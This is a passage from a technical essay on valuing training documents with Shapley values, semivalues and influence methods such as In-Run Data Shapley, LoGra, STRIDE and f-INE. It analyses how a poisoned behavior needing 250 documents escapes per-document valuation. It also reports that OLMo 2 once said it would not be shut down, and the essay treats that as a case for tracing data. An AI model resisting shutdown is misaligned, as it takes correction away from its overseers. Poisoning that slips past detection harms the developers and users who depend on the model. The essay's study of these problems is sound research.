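Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the output meets all of the following conditions:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $U(D) - U(\emptyset)$, the whole improvement over having no data. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and a guess would be right 50% of the time, the values divide up 40 percentage points. Harmful documents have negative values, so the positive ones may add up to more than 40.
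- Symmetry: if $i$ and $j$ add the same amount to every subset that contains neither, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$. The two copies of the chapter meet this condition. It makes no difference who wrote a document, how long the work took or which copy came first.
- Null player: if adding $i$ never changes the utility, whichever documents are already there, then $\phi_i = 0$. This is a stricter test than a leave-one-out value of zero. A adds nothing to the other two documents together, but it isn't a null player, because it adds 60 when it comes first.
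- Additivity: if $U = U_1 + U_2$, then $\phi_i(U) = \phi_i(U_1) + \phi_i(U_2)$. A model's loss on a test is usually the sum of its losses on the separate questions, so a document's value for the whole test is the sum of its values for each question. Perplexity, which is an exponential of the average loss, does not split up this way.

Some sources count three axioms instead of four. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, the efficiency axiom in Shapley's own list also covers null players.

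The repair assistant shows why these conditions leave only one answer. Let $[T]$ stand for a simple utility function that is 1 if all the documents in $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. The assistant's score is then

$$U = 60[A] + 60[A'] - 60[A,A'] + 40[A,C] + 40[A',C] - 40[A,A',C].$$

Within each term, the documents in the bracket are interchangeable, so by symmetry they have equal values. Every other document is a null player with a value of zero. Efficiency then requires the documents in the bracket to split the term's amount equally, and additivity lets us add up the terms. A gets $60 - 60/2 + 40/2 - 40/3 = 36.7$. Any utility function breaks down into terms of this kind, so the same steps determine every document's value.

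This argument requires the efficiency condition, because leave-one-out values also meet the other three. Ghorbani and Zou listed only those three and incorrectly stated that they determine the formula up to a constant multiple.

### Are the axioms fair?

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* argues that this uniqueness removes uncertainty about which attribution method to use. That is true only for someone who accepts all four axioms, and each is disputable as a principle of fairness.

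Experiments suggest that many people reject the null player axiom. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2022) asked participants to divide money among three other people after seeing what each combination of the three could earn. In one of their examples, the trio earns \$900, the possible pairs would earn \$800, \$600 and \$400, and nobody can earn anything alone. The Shapley values are \$400, \$300 and \$200. In the main experiment, participants' average choices were close to a weighted average of the Shapley value (about 37%) and an equal split (about 63%). Participants respected symmetry and additivity, but they clearly violated the null player axiom by giving money to people who added nothing to any group. The results were very similar when the researchers assigned earning power at random instead of basing it on a quiz.

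*Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games* (D'Eon and Larson, 2020) reports a larger departure from the Shapley value. In the study, 149 participants divided gold among three characters in a video game, some of whom could also earn gold alone. Their divisions violated both the null player axiom and additivity, and gave much more weight than the Shapley value does to what each character could earn alone. This may explain why additivity did better in the other study, where nobody could earn anything alone. It's hard to say which result is the better guide for text. A single document can't train a useful language model, so we learn very little from what each document could achieve alone.

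Additivity had critics well before these experiments. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which is about a different use of Shapley values in machine learning, quotes the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". The objection is that the sum of two games often has no clear meaning. The axiom is easier to defend for data, because adding up test questions has a clear meaning. But the uniqueness argument also applies additivity to terms that no real test measures, such as $-60[A,A']$, a loss of 60 points whenever both copies are present.

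Under symmetry, an original and its copy receive equal credit. Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, show that if a company duplicates an entire dataset and trains on both versions, the duplicates receive half of the total value. Copying costs a seller almost nothing (*A Survey on Data Pricing*, 2020). Zheng and colleagues propose counting only the orders in which original data come before data derived from them. For the repair assistant, A and C would then come before A′, and the values would be 80 for A, 20 for C and 0 for the copy. This method requires knowing which text is the original, which retraining cannot reveal because the two are identical.

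The efficiency axiom requires the whole improvement to be divided among the documents, although engineers and computers also helped to produce it. Suppose we add a fourth player, the developer, without whom the score is always zero. The developer then gets 56.7 of the 100 points, A and A′ get 13.3 each, and C gets 16.7. C now ranks above the copies of the chapter, even though none of the documents has changed. The axioms don't determine whether to include the developer, because they apply only after someone has chosen the players.

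*Fairness and Fair Division* (2022) discusses the philosopher John Broome's rival view that fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to how strong those claims are. A claim could presumably rest on a promise, which measuring marginal contributions would not detect. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly according to their Data Shapley values, and they noted that their framework leaves out matters such as privacy.

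### Weighting the subsets differently

In machine learning, efficiency has drawn more criticism than the other three axioms. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou (2021) argue that it isn't essential, because many uses of data valuation need only a ranking. Someone looking for mislabeled examples starts with the lowest-ranked ones, and multiplying all the values by ten would not change the order.

Researchers call any rule that meets the other three axioms a semivalue. Like the Shapley value, a semivalue is a weighted average of a document's marginal contributions, but subsets of different sizes can have different weights. One way to compare the rules is to imagine building a subset at random, where each of the other documents joins with probability $t$. If $S_t$ is the resulting subset, then the expected gain from adding document $i$ is

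$$g_i(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(S_t \cup \{i\}) - U(S_t)\,\right].$$

The rules differ only in how they choose $t$:

- Leave-one-out sets $t = 1$, so all the other documents are always present.
- The Banzhaf value sets $t = 1/2$. Every subset of the other documents is then equally likely, and the value is the plain average $\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S}\left[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\right]$.
- The Shapley value averages $g_i(t)$ over all $t$ from 0 to 1 with equal weight.
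- Beta Shapley averages $g_i(t)$ with weights proportional to $t^{\beta-1}(1-t)^{\alpha-1}$. Beta(1,1) is the Shapley value. Raising $\alpha$ shifts the weight toward small subsets, and raising $\beta$ shifts it toward large ones, so that Beta(1,$\beta$) approaches leave-one-out as $\beta$ grows.

For the repair assistant, $g_A(t) = (1-t)(60+40t)$, because A adds something only if A′ is absent, and adds more if C is present. C adds 40 if at least one copy is present, so $g_C(t) = 40\left(1-(1-t)^2\right)$. The rules then give these values:

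| Rule | Average $t$ | A | A′ | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.8 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 37.3 | 72 |
| Shapley, or Beta(1,1) | 0.5 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 100 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 120 |

Without efficiency, the values are not shares of the performance gained. The Banzhaf values add up to 110 when there are 100 points to divide. A fixed correction won't solve this because the total depends on the utility function as well as the rule. Kwon and Zou proved that two semivalues with the same total for every utility function must be identical, so the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose values always add up to the performance gained.

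One could still divide each value by the sum of all the values. *Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses that rule to turn Shapley values into payments. Rescaling the Banzhaf values this way gives 36.4, 36.4 and 27.3, which add up to 100 apart from rounding. But the rescaled values satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom without being Shapley values, so they can't also satisfy additivity. A document's value for two tests together may then differ from the sum of its values for each test. Rescaling the leave-one-out values would give all 100 points to C.

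The ranking also changes. C is the most valuable document under leave-one-out and Beta(1,4), and the least valuable under the other three rules. Some departures from efficiency are harmless, such as multiplying the values by ten, but choosing a different weighting is a larger change. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) therefore treats data values as relative to both a utility function and a choice of weights.

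Some weights have practical advantages. Kwon and Zou looked at datasets of 200 examples, a tenth of them mislabeled, and compared the average marginal contributions of correctly labeled and mislabeled examples. The two groups differed clearly when few other examples were present but became indistinguishable once there were more than about 150, so Kwon and Zou give small subsets more weight. The main advantage of the Banzhaf value is that its rankings are more stable when performance scores are noisy.

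These arguments are about finding bad examples, and they don't carry over easily to authors' claims about a commercial model. A rule that favors small subsets values a document mainly for its effect on models trained on a small fraction of the corpus, and nobody may ever build those models. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) calls leave-one-out retraining the most direct and conceptually faithful approach to valuation. That seems right for measuring what the existing model would lose without one document, whereas the Shapley value divides credit for the whole model among its documents.

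### A behavior that needs 250 documents

The poisoning experiments suggest a harder case for all of these rules. Suppose a model shows some behavior if and only if its training data include at least 250 documents of a certain kind, though real thresholds are presumably less sharp. Let $U$ be 1 if the behavior appears and 0 if it doesn't.

With 300 such documents in the corpus, the behavior appears when the 250th is added, and that document gets all the credit. Each of the 300 is equally likely to be the 250th, so each has a Shapley value of 1/300. Each has a leave-one-out value of 0, because the other 299 are still enough to produce the behavior. But removing any 51 of them leaves 249 and ends the behavior.

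| | Exactly 250 documents | 300 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out value of each | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 1/250 | 1/300 |
| Banzhaf value of each | about $10^{-75}$ | less than $10^{-32}$ |
| Removals needed to end the behavior | 1 | 51 |

The leave-one-out value falls from 1 to 0 between the two cases, while the Shapley value barely changes. The Banzhaf value is practically zero in both. If each of 299 other documents has a 50% chance of being included, about 150 will be present, and the chance of exactly 249 is negligible. The 300 Banzhaf values add up to less than $10^{-29}$, although the documents together are the sole cause of the behavior. This can happen because the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency.

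Documents of other kinds are null players here, so each of the 300 has a Shapley value of 1/300 whether the corpus holds a thousand documents or a billion.

Adding up the values of a group's documents doesn't show how much the behavior depends on the group either. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes axioms for valuing groups and proves that only summing the members' individual Shapley values satisfies them. A group of 51 documents then has a value of 51/300, or 17%, but removing it eliminates 100% of the behavior. If one owner holds all 51 and counts as a single player, the value is 51/250, or 20.4%, still far below the loss from removal.

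A decisive group can therefore consist entirely of documents with tiny individual values. A developer who listed every document with a Shapley value above 1% would find none of the 300. The developer also couldn't tell from the values whether there is a threshold. Suppose instead that each of the 300 documents strengthened the behavior by 1/300 of its full strength, whatever else was in the training data. Their Shapley values would be the same, but removing 51 of them would weaken the behavior by only 17%. To tell the two cases apart, the developer would have to remove documents in groups and retrain the model.

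## Can Shapley values be computed for a large language model?

An exact Shapley value requires a separately trained model for every subset of the documents. Thirty documents have more than a billion subsets, and a pretraining corpus has many millions of documents, so nobody can compute exact values for a large language model by retraining. Researchers have found procedures that need much less computation, and some run on models with billions of parameters. But most save computation by changing what the value measures, and the ones that run on the largest models don't estimate Shapley values.

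### Sampling the orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders gives an unbiased estimate of it. Ghorbani and Zou built their main method, truncated Monte Carlo, on this idea:

1. Put the documents in a random order and score a model with no training data.
2. Add the next document, train a new model on everything added so far, and score it. The change in the score is the document's marginal contribution in this order.
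3. Repeat step 2 until the score comes within a set tolerance of the score of a model trained on all the data. Then stop, and record a contribution of zero for every remaining document.
4. Draw a new order and start again. Average each document's contributions over all the orders, and finish when the averages settle.

Ghorbani and Zou base the tolerance on the noise in the test: they resample the test questions, see how much the score varies, and treat smaller differences as negligible. If the score comes within the tolerance of the full-data score after a quarter of the documents, the other three quarters of the training runs, which use the most text, are unnecessary. If training compute is proportional to the amount of text, the runs still needed use about a sixteenth of the compute for the full order.

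On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the exact values. On larger artificial datasets, stopping every order after 25% of the examples gave a ranking with a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from complete orders.

Early stopping works well for typical examples, but it undervalues the documents that matter here. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, one of which is about the discontinued pump, so the manual adds 0.1 percentage points wherever it comes in the order. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, the procedure can stop before it reaches the manual. If it always stops after a quarter of the documents, the manual gets credit in only a quarter of the orders, and its estimated value is 0.025 instead of 0.1. If the gain requires two documents together, both must come before the stop, which happens in about one order in sixteen. A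 behavior that needs 250 of 300 documents would almost never appear, because the first quarter of an order contains only about 75 of them. Sampling more orders doesn't correct this bias.

A developer can avoid the bias by scoring the behavior itself. The score then stays at zero until the 250th document arrives, so the procedure doesn't stop early. But the developer has to know in advance which behavior to look for, and has to do most of the computation that stopping early would have avoided.

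Sampling error remains even without early stopping. According to *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022), $m$ orders are enough to estimate one document's value to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $r$ is the range of the document's marginal contributions. In the case of the 300 documents, each contribution is 0 or 1, so $r = 1$, and the true value is about 0.0033. Estimating it to within 0.001 with 95% probability takes 1.8 million orders by this formula. The formula is pessimistic, and about 13,000 orders would be enough here, but each order involves at least 250 training runs. After 100 orders, at least 200 of the 300 documents would still have an estimated value of exactly zero, because each order gives credit to only one of them.

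### Cheaper models and larger players

Some models are so simple that the Shapley value has a direct formula. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* points to an exact algorithm that Jia and colleagues published in 2019 for nearest-neighbor classifiers, which answer a question by looking up the most similar training examples. In the simplest version, the classifier uses only the single nearest example. Number the examples from the nearest to the farthest, and let $m_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Then

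$$\phi_n = \frac{m_n}{n}, \qquad \phi_i = \phi_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{i}.$$

The formula is short because an example can change the answer only when no closer example is present. Computing the values takes one sort and one pass through the list instead of repeated retraining.

To use this method for a language model, a developer would convert each document into a list of numbers and measure distances between the lists. The resulting values are exact for the lookup classifier, but the developer wants values for the language model. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* objects that it is unclear how closely such substitutes approximate the original training process or how to interpret their values. The objection seems particularly strong for text, since a document may influence an answer without resembling it.

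A closer substitute exists for fine-tuning. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, introduced FreeShap, which replaces each fine-tuning run with a regression. For every example, it computes how the pretrained model's output responds to each parameter. A table $K$, the kernel, records how similar these responses are for every pair of examples. The predicted output for a question $x$ after fine-tuning on a subset $S$ is then

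$$f_S(x) = K(x, S)\,K(S, S)^{-1}\,Y_S,$$

where $Y_S$ holds the correct labels. The table for any subset is just a part of the full table, so the program builds it once and then solves a set of equations for each subset. It still samples orders.

Wang and colleagues compared FreeShap's values with those from ordinary sampling and real fine-tuning on four classification tasks, using 500 training examples and the language model BERT. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.84, compared with 0.28 to 0.68 for a method that trains for only one pass through the data. They also applied FreeShap to Llama 2, a much larger model. FreeShap covers tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and they left text generation to future work. It takes the pretrained model as given, so it can't value the pretraining documents.

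For models trained on human preferences, *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, from December 2025, replaces most of the training with arithmetic. Preference data consists of pairs of responses to a prompt, with one marked as better. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_i$ be the model after training on source $i$ alone. For a family of common training methods, the paper proves that the model trained on a group of sources $S$, one source after another, satisfies

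$$\log \pi_S(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \sum_{i \in S}\left[\log \pi_i(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right] + c_S(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when someone compares two responses to the same prompt. With ten sources, a developer can train 10 models instead of 1,023 and calculate the results for the other combinations. The utility function must compare responses from a fixed list, because the formula doesn't generate new text.

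The proof assumes that every training stage reaches its exact optimum, which real training doesn't. It also assumes that the model is trained on one source after another, whereas a developer might pool the sources. Suppose training on a source triples the probability of one response relative to another. Training on an identical copy afterward would raise that factor to nine, but pooling the two copies would leave it at three. The values therefore depend on the training method as well as the data.

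Another way to reduce the work is to group the data and treat each group, such as everything from one owner, as a single player. Ghorbani and Zou sorted 60,000 hospital records into 146 groups by age, gender and race. To value a single item, Sun and colleagues keep the items in its group as separate players and treat each other group as one player. With 100 items in ten equal groups, this leaves 19 players and 524,288 subsets instead of about $10^{30}$. They also train a network to predict the values for each new test case without further retraining, but they tested it only on image classification.

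Computing Shapley values for pretraining data is impractical even with few owners. Twenty owners have 1,048,576 subsets, and exact values require training a model on each one. If the owners supplied equal amounts of text, the average subset would contain half the corpus, so the total compute would equal about 524,000 full training runs. Sampling 100 orders of the owners without early stopping would still take as much compute as 1,050 full runs. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of one pass through a language model's pretraining data at often more than \$1 million. At that price, the sampled version would cost about \$1 billion.

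Grouping also changes the result, as it did for the group of 51 documents, so an owner's value depends on how the developer defines the groups. The total also doesn't show which of the owner's documents mattered.

### Following one training run

*Data Shapley in One Training Run*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, avoids retraining by valuing documents while the model trains. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats every training step as a small game. At step $t$, the training program has parameters $w_t$ and a batch of documents $B$. The utility of a subset $S$ of the batch is the amount by which the loss on a chosen validation text would fall if only the documents in $S$ contributed to the step:

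$$U_t(S) = \ell_{\text{val}}(w_t) - \ell_{\text{val}}\Big(w_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} g_z\Big).$$

Here $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on document $z$, and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, or step size. The paper uses the opposite sign; here, helpful documents have positive values. By the additivity axiom, a document's values at separate steps add up to its value for the summed utility. A document's value is zero at any step whose batch doesn't include it.

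A batch of 16 documents has 65,536 subsets, so even one step would be expensive to value by brute force. But a single step changes the model very little, which makes a simple approximation accurate. To first order, the documents' effects on the validation loss just add up, and each document's Shapley value is

$$\phi_t(z) \approx \eta_t\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_z.$$

The value is positive if training on the document moves the parameters in a direction that also improves predictions of the validation text. The second-order version includes the curvature of the validation loss, $\mathbf{H}_{\text{val}}$:

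$$\phi_t(z) \approx \eta_t\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g_z - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, g_z^\top \mathbf{H}_{\text{val}} \sum_{j \in B} g_j.$$

The new term accounts for overlap between documents. If a batch contains several copies of an article, they all push the parameters in the same direction, and the term can lower the value of each copy.

These formulas need a separate gradient for every document, whereas ordinary training computes only their sum. Computing them one at a time would take a separate backward pass (the calculation that produces gradients) for each document. The researchers found a way around this. A linear layer, the main building block of a language model, multiplies an input vector $a$ by a table of weights. One document's gradient for that table is the product of two vectors, $a$ and the gradient $b$ of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For two documents with a single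 token each, the dot product of their gradients is therefore

$$g_1 \cdot g_2 = (a_1 \cdot a_2)(b_1 \cdot b_2).$$

The training program already has every $a$ and $b$. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, it can compute two dot products of 768 numbers instead of one of 589,824. Longer texts require more arithmetic but no additional pass. The program adds the validation text to the batch, runs one backward pass, computes the dot products, and excludes the validation text when it updates the parameters. The second-order version needs one more backward pass.

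The researchers measured the speed on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, using one graphics processor (GPU):

| Training method | Training examples per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 |
| First-order values | 70.5 |
| Second-order values | 34.4 |
| First-order values with separate gradients | 4.2 |
| Second-order values with separate gradients | 1.8 |

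Computing first-order values slowed training by about 7%, and computing second-order values slowed it by a little more than half. The paper describes its technique as over 30 times faster than computing separate gradients, but in these measurements it was 17 to 19 times faster.

The experiments trained GPT-2 and the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia on text from the Pile, a public pretraining dataset. One test compared the approximate values within a batch of 16 examples with estimates from 1,000 random orderings of those examples. The rankings had a correlation of 0.99 at a normal learning rate and 0.79 at an unusually high one. This supports the approximation for a single training step, but it doesn't test whether the summed values predict how the model would change if a document were left out of training.

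A second test did involve retraining. The scored data came from 20,000 steps with 16 sequences each, or roughly 330 million tokens. About 16% of the sequences had negative values, and some were plainly junk, such as long strings of meaningless numbers. A new GPT-2 model trained without the negative-value sequences needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Filtering by influence functions worked almost as well.

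In a third test, the researchers used GPT-4 to rewrite training passages and then ranked 320,000 training sequences by how much each helped the model predict the rewritten versions. The original passage ranked first for a paraphrase and about 32nd for a heavy paraphrase. For a new text on a similar topic, such as a story about a violinist in place of an article about a rock band, the original ranked about 142nd on average, compared with about 20,900th when sequences were ranked by shared words. The original therefore helped the model predict text that hardly resembled it, although the average covers only three originals.

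In-Run Data Shapley values data for one model from one training run, which suits an author who wants to know about a particular chatbot. But the parameters $w_t$ at each step come from the full run, so they still reflect a document's earlier effects on the model. The method measures what would change at that step if the document were dropped from the batch, not how the model would differ if it had been trained without the document from the start.

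In-Run Data Shapley averages over subsets within a batch, but across batches it keeps the order in which the model trained on the documents. Two identical documents can therefore have very different values, depending on when the model trained on them. If the repair assistant trains on the documents one at a time in the order A, C, A′, then A gets 60 points, C gets 40 and A′, the second copy, gets nothing. That is one of the six orders in the Shapley calculation. In the paper's results, general web pages had positive values for a mathematical validation text in the first few steps, then negative values, and eventually values near zero. The four axioms hold for the summed per-step utility, but that utility doesn't measure how a model trained on each subset would perform.

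The method also has two practical limits. The developer must choose the validation text before training, so answering a question that comes up later, perhaps in a lawsuit, requires a cruder estimate from saved copies of the model. The formulas assume plain gradient descent, which the researchers used to approximate AdamW, the common method they trained their models with, which rescales the step for each parameter.

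### Influence scores at larger scale

LoGra, a method Choe and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, can score documents after training, for questions nobody anticipated. It computes influence functions, which need the gradient of every training document. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes, so storing them all is impossible and recomputing them for every set of questions is very slow.

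LoGra compresses the gradients. A standard method multiplies each gradient by a large table to reduce it to a few thousand numbers, but for a model of this size the table would take up 128 terabytes. LoGra uses the same structure as the dot-product trick above to compress the vectors $a$ and $b$ separately and then multiply the results, which reduces the table to about 1 gigabyte. It stores the compressed gradients on disk and scores a new answer by searching through them.

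Choe and colleagues applied LoGra to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a billion tokens of web text. On one GPU, it scored about 79,000 pairs of training and test texts per second. The method that Grosse and colleagues used scored 12.2, so LoGra was almost 6,500 times faster. Memory use fell from 75 to 15 gigabytes, but LoGra needed 3.5 terabytes of disk space. For 256 test texts, the older method would have needed 11,300 GPU hours.

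LoGra's scores, which the paper calls data valuation, approximate leave-one-out values, not Shapley values. They therefore have the same problem with duplicates as leave-one-out values, and they don't add up to the model's performance. Choe and colleagues also found that raw scores were often highest for odd documents with very large gradients, so they divided each score by a measure of the document's influence on itself.

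The evidence for LoGra's accuracy comes from models much smaller than Llama 3. Choe and colleagues retrained image classifiers and GPT-2 up to 1,800 times, and found LoGra slightly less accurate than the older method but more accurate than the others they tried. For Llama 3, they checked only whether the top documents resembled the model's answers. They didn't know what Meta had trained the model on and assumed that it included most of the web text they scored, so some of the highest-scoring documents may not have been in the training data.

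A more recent method does have retraining results for larger models. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, avoid gradients for individual documents altogether. Their method works on overlapping random subsets of the training data:

1. For each subset, train a small add-on that changes the finished model's outputs. The add-on should improve predictions on the subset and leave predictions on other text alone, in imitation of further training on the subset.
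2. Give the model a test text, switch on each add-on in turn, and record how much the loss changes.
3. Look for document scores, most of them zero, that add up to the recorded changes.

If $y$ lists the recorded changes and $M_{ki}$ is 1 when document $i$ is in subset $k$, the last step finds the scores $w$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - Mw \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1.$$

The second term penalizes nonzero scores. The largest application had 1,000 subsets and 11.4 million training examples, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. STRIDE can pick one only by assuming that few documents matter for any given answer. A short list of influential documents from STRIDE is therefore weak evidence that influence is concentrated.

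STRIDE also assumes that the effects of documents are additive, meaning that a document contributes the same amount to any subset it is added to. A document's Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out values would then be identical, but they differed for the repair assistant.

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE's scores on four models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, the largest of which was trained on 18.2 billion tokens. They summed the scores of the documents in each of 256 subsets and compared the ranking with the subsets' true effects. The average correlation was 0.16 to 0.18 for STRIDE and 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGra, where 1 is perfect. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model, against 52 for LoGra, partly by extrapolation. STRIDE did better on this test, but a correlation of 0.17 means that its scores explain only about 3% of the variation in the rankings. Correlations for fine-tuning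 data were mostly somewhat higher, from 0.16 to 0.40.

Dagli and colleagues give only examples for models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. In one, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 said that it would not be shut down, and STRIDE traced the answer to advice for federal contractors during a US government shutdown. That text may have shaped the answer, or the two may only have a word in common. Only retraining the model without the text could show which is true.

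### What a commercial developer could run

None of these methods has produced Shapley values for the pretraining documents of a commercial-scale model. In-Run Data Shapley comes closest to the original definition, and its largest test was on a model with 410 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to a model with 52 billion parameters, but they covered only a fraction of the corpus and estimated the effect of small, local changes to the training data.

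Computing power may not be the main obstacle for a large developer. Choe and colleagues put Llama 3's pretraining data at 15 trillion tokens. If LoGra's compute and storage needs grew in proportion, compressing and storing the gradients would take about 890,000 GPU hours and 52,500 terabytes of disk space. At the prices they quote, the processing would cost about \$3.5 million and the storage about \$1,600 an hour. In-Run Data Shapley would also add little training time if its 7% slowdown persisted at that scale, which nobody has shown. Checking the scores remains unaffordable because it requires retraining the model many times on different data.

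For everyone except the developer, access is the larger obstacle. In-Run Data Shapley runs inside the training program, so only the developer can use it. FreeShap, LoGra and STRIDE work on a finished model, but they need its parameters and its training documents. Outsiders can download the parameters of a model such as Llama 3 but not its pretraining data, and they can get neither for a chatbot available only through a website. Independent researchers can do the full analysis on models whose developers publish both, such as OLMo 2. A publisher that wants a score for its own articles in a commercial model has to rely on the developer, who also chooses the method, the validation text and how documents are grouped.

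## How stable are the values?

A developer who valued the same documents twice might get two different rankings. Part of the difference would come from chance, such as the random order in which the model trained on the documents, and more computation can reduce that part. But the ranking also depends on how the developer cleaned the data and tested the model, and on which valuation method they used. Two developers can have good reasons to make these choices differently, and more computation would make each ranking more precise without removing the differences these choices cause.

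### Training the same model twice

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia tested how much randomness in training changes data values. They valued images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in five runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the chance elements of training. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out values, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values.

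A leave-one-out or Shapley ranking from one run was almost useless for predicting the ranking from the next. Fewer than 10% of the images in the top half in one run were in the top half in all five, compared with about 6% for random rankings. Removing one image presumably changed the score far less than changing the seed did, so the estimates were mostly noise.

Wang and Jia argue for the Banzhaf value with a worst-case analysis. Suppose that, at every subset size, adding document $i$ improves the score by at least $\tau$ more than adding document $j$ does, on average. They define the safety margin as the smallest total error in the scores that could still reverse the ranking of such a pair. The total error is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all $2^n$ subsets. The margins are

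- $\tau$ for leave-one-out,
- $\tau\,(n-1)\Big/\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\binom{n-2}{k-1}^{-1}}$ for the Shapley value,
- $\tau\,2^{\,n/2-1}$ for the Banzhaf value, the largest of any semivalue.

With 20 documents, these come to $\tau$ for leave-one-out, about $13\tau$ for the Shapley value and $512\tau$ for the Banzhaf value. An error does the most damage on the subsets with the most weight. Leave-one-out uses only the full set and the sets with one document missing, so errors in two scores can reverse the ranking of two documents. The Shapley value gives a lot of weight to each very small or very large subset, because there are few of them. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so an error in a few scores has little effect.

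Averaging also takes less computation with the Banzhaf value. A developer can train many models on random subsets that each include about half the documents. To value a document, the developer subtracts the average score of the models trained without it from the average score of those trained with it, so every model contributes to the estimate for every document. Wang and Jia show that this procedure doesn't work for the Shapley value.

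But a stable ranking can still be wrong. Ranking documents alphabetically, for example, would be perfectly stable. The Banzhaf value describes models trained on about half the data, and it assigned almost no value to any of the 300 documents that jointly caused a behavior. When Wang and Jia used the values to find mislabeled examples in 13 datasets, the Banzhaf value did best on six. On a fraud dataset, it scored 0.47 and the Shapley value scored 0.65, where 1 means finding every mislabeled example and flagging no others.

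### Influence as a hypothesis test

Influence scores computed without retraining also depend on chance. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits and changed the training order only by swapping the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images scored high when the network trained on it early and much lower when it came later.

They also question whether a single number can rank documents. Suppose removing one document always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of training runs and otherwise does nothing. The two removals have the same average effect, but a developer who will retrain only once can count on a gain only from the first. A developer who trains many models and keeps the best would gain more from the second.

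Their alternative treats influence as a test. Imagine training many models with a document and many without it, and recording the same measurement on each. Someone then sees one result and has to decide whether the document was missing. Let $\alpha$ be the share of false alarms and $\beta$ the share of missing documents that go undetected. If the results follow bell curves with equal spread, the document's influence is

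$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. This $\mu$ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. At $\mu = 0$ the test does no better than guessing. At $\mu = 2$, a test with 5% false alarms would notice the missing document 64% of the time. Panda and colleagues prove that a long series of similar training steps approaches this bell-curve case, much as sums of random numbers do, so that $\mu$ alone can rank the documents.

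Computing $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs. Their method, f-INE, estimates it from one run, with the help of an auxiliary model:

1. At many points in training, take a random batch that includes the document and another that doesn't.
2. Measure how well each batch's gradient lines up with the gradient for the test question.
3. Subtract the corresponding signal from the auxiliary model, which makes the measurements less dependent on one another.
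4. Estimate $\mu$ from how well a threshold can separate the two sets of measurements.

The researchers tested f-INE on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on data that included 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden. The 20% of examples that f-INE ranked highest included more than 60% of the biased ones. The top 20% under LESS, a method that averages the same kind of gradient measurements, included 44%. Across three training runs, the relative variation of f-INE's scores was on average 64% lower than that of LESS's scores.

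That is a real improvement, though three runs are few, and measurements from a single run may miss some of the variation between runs. The score is also hard to convert into money because it measures how reliably someone could detect that a document was missing, not how much the document improved the model. A document that adds 0.1 points has a $\mu$ of 2 if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and a $\mu$ of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 0.5 points.

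### Filling in missing data

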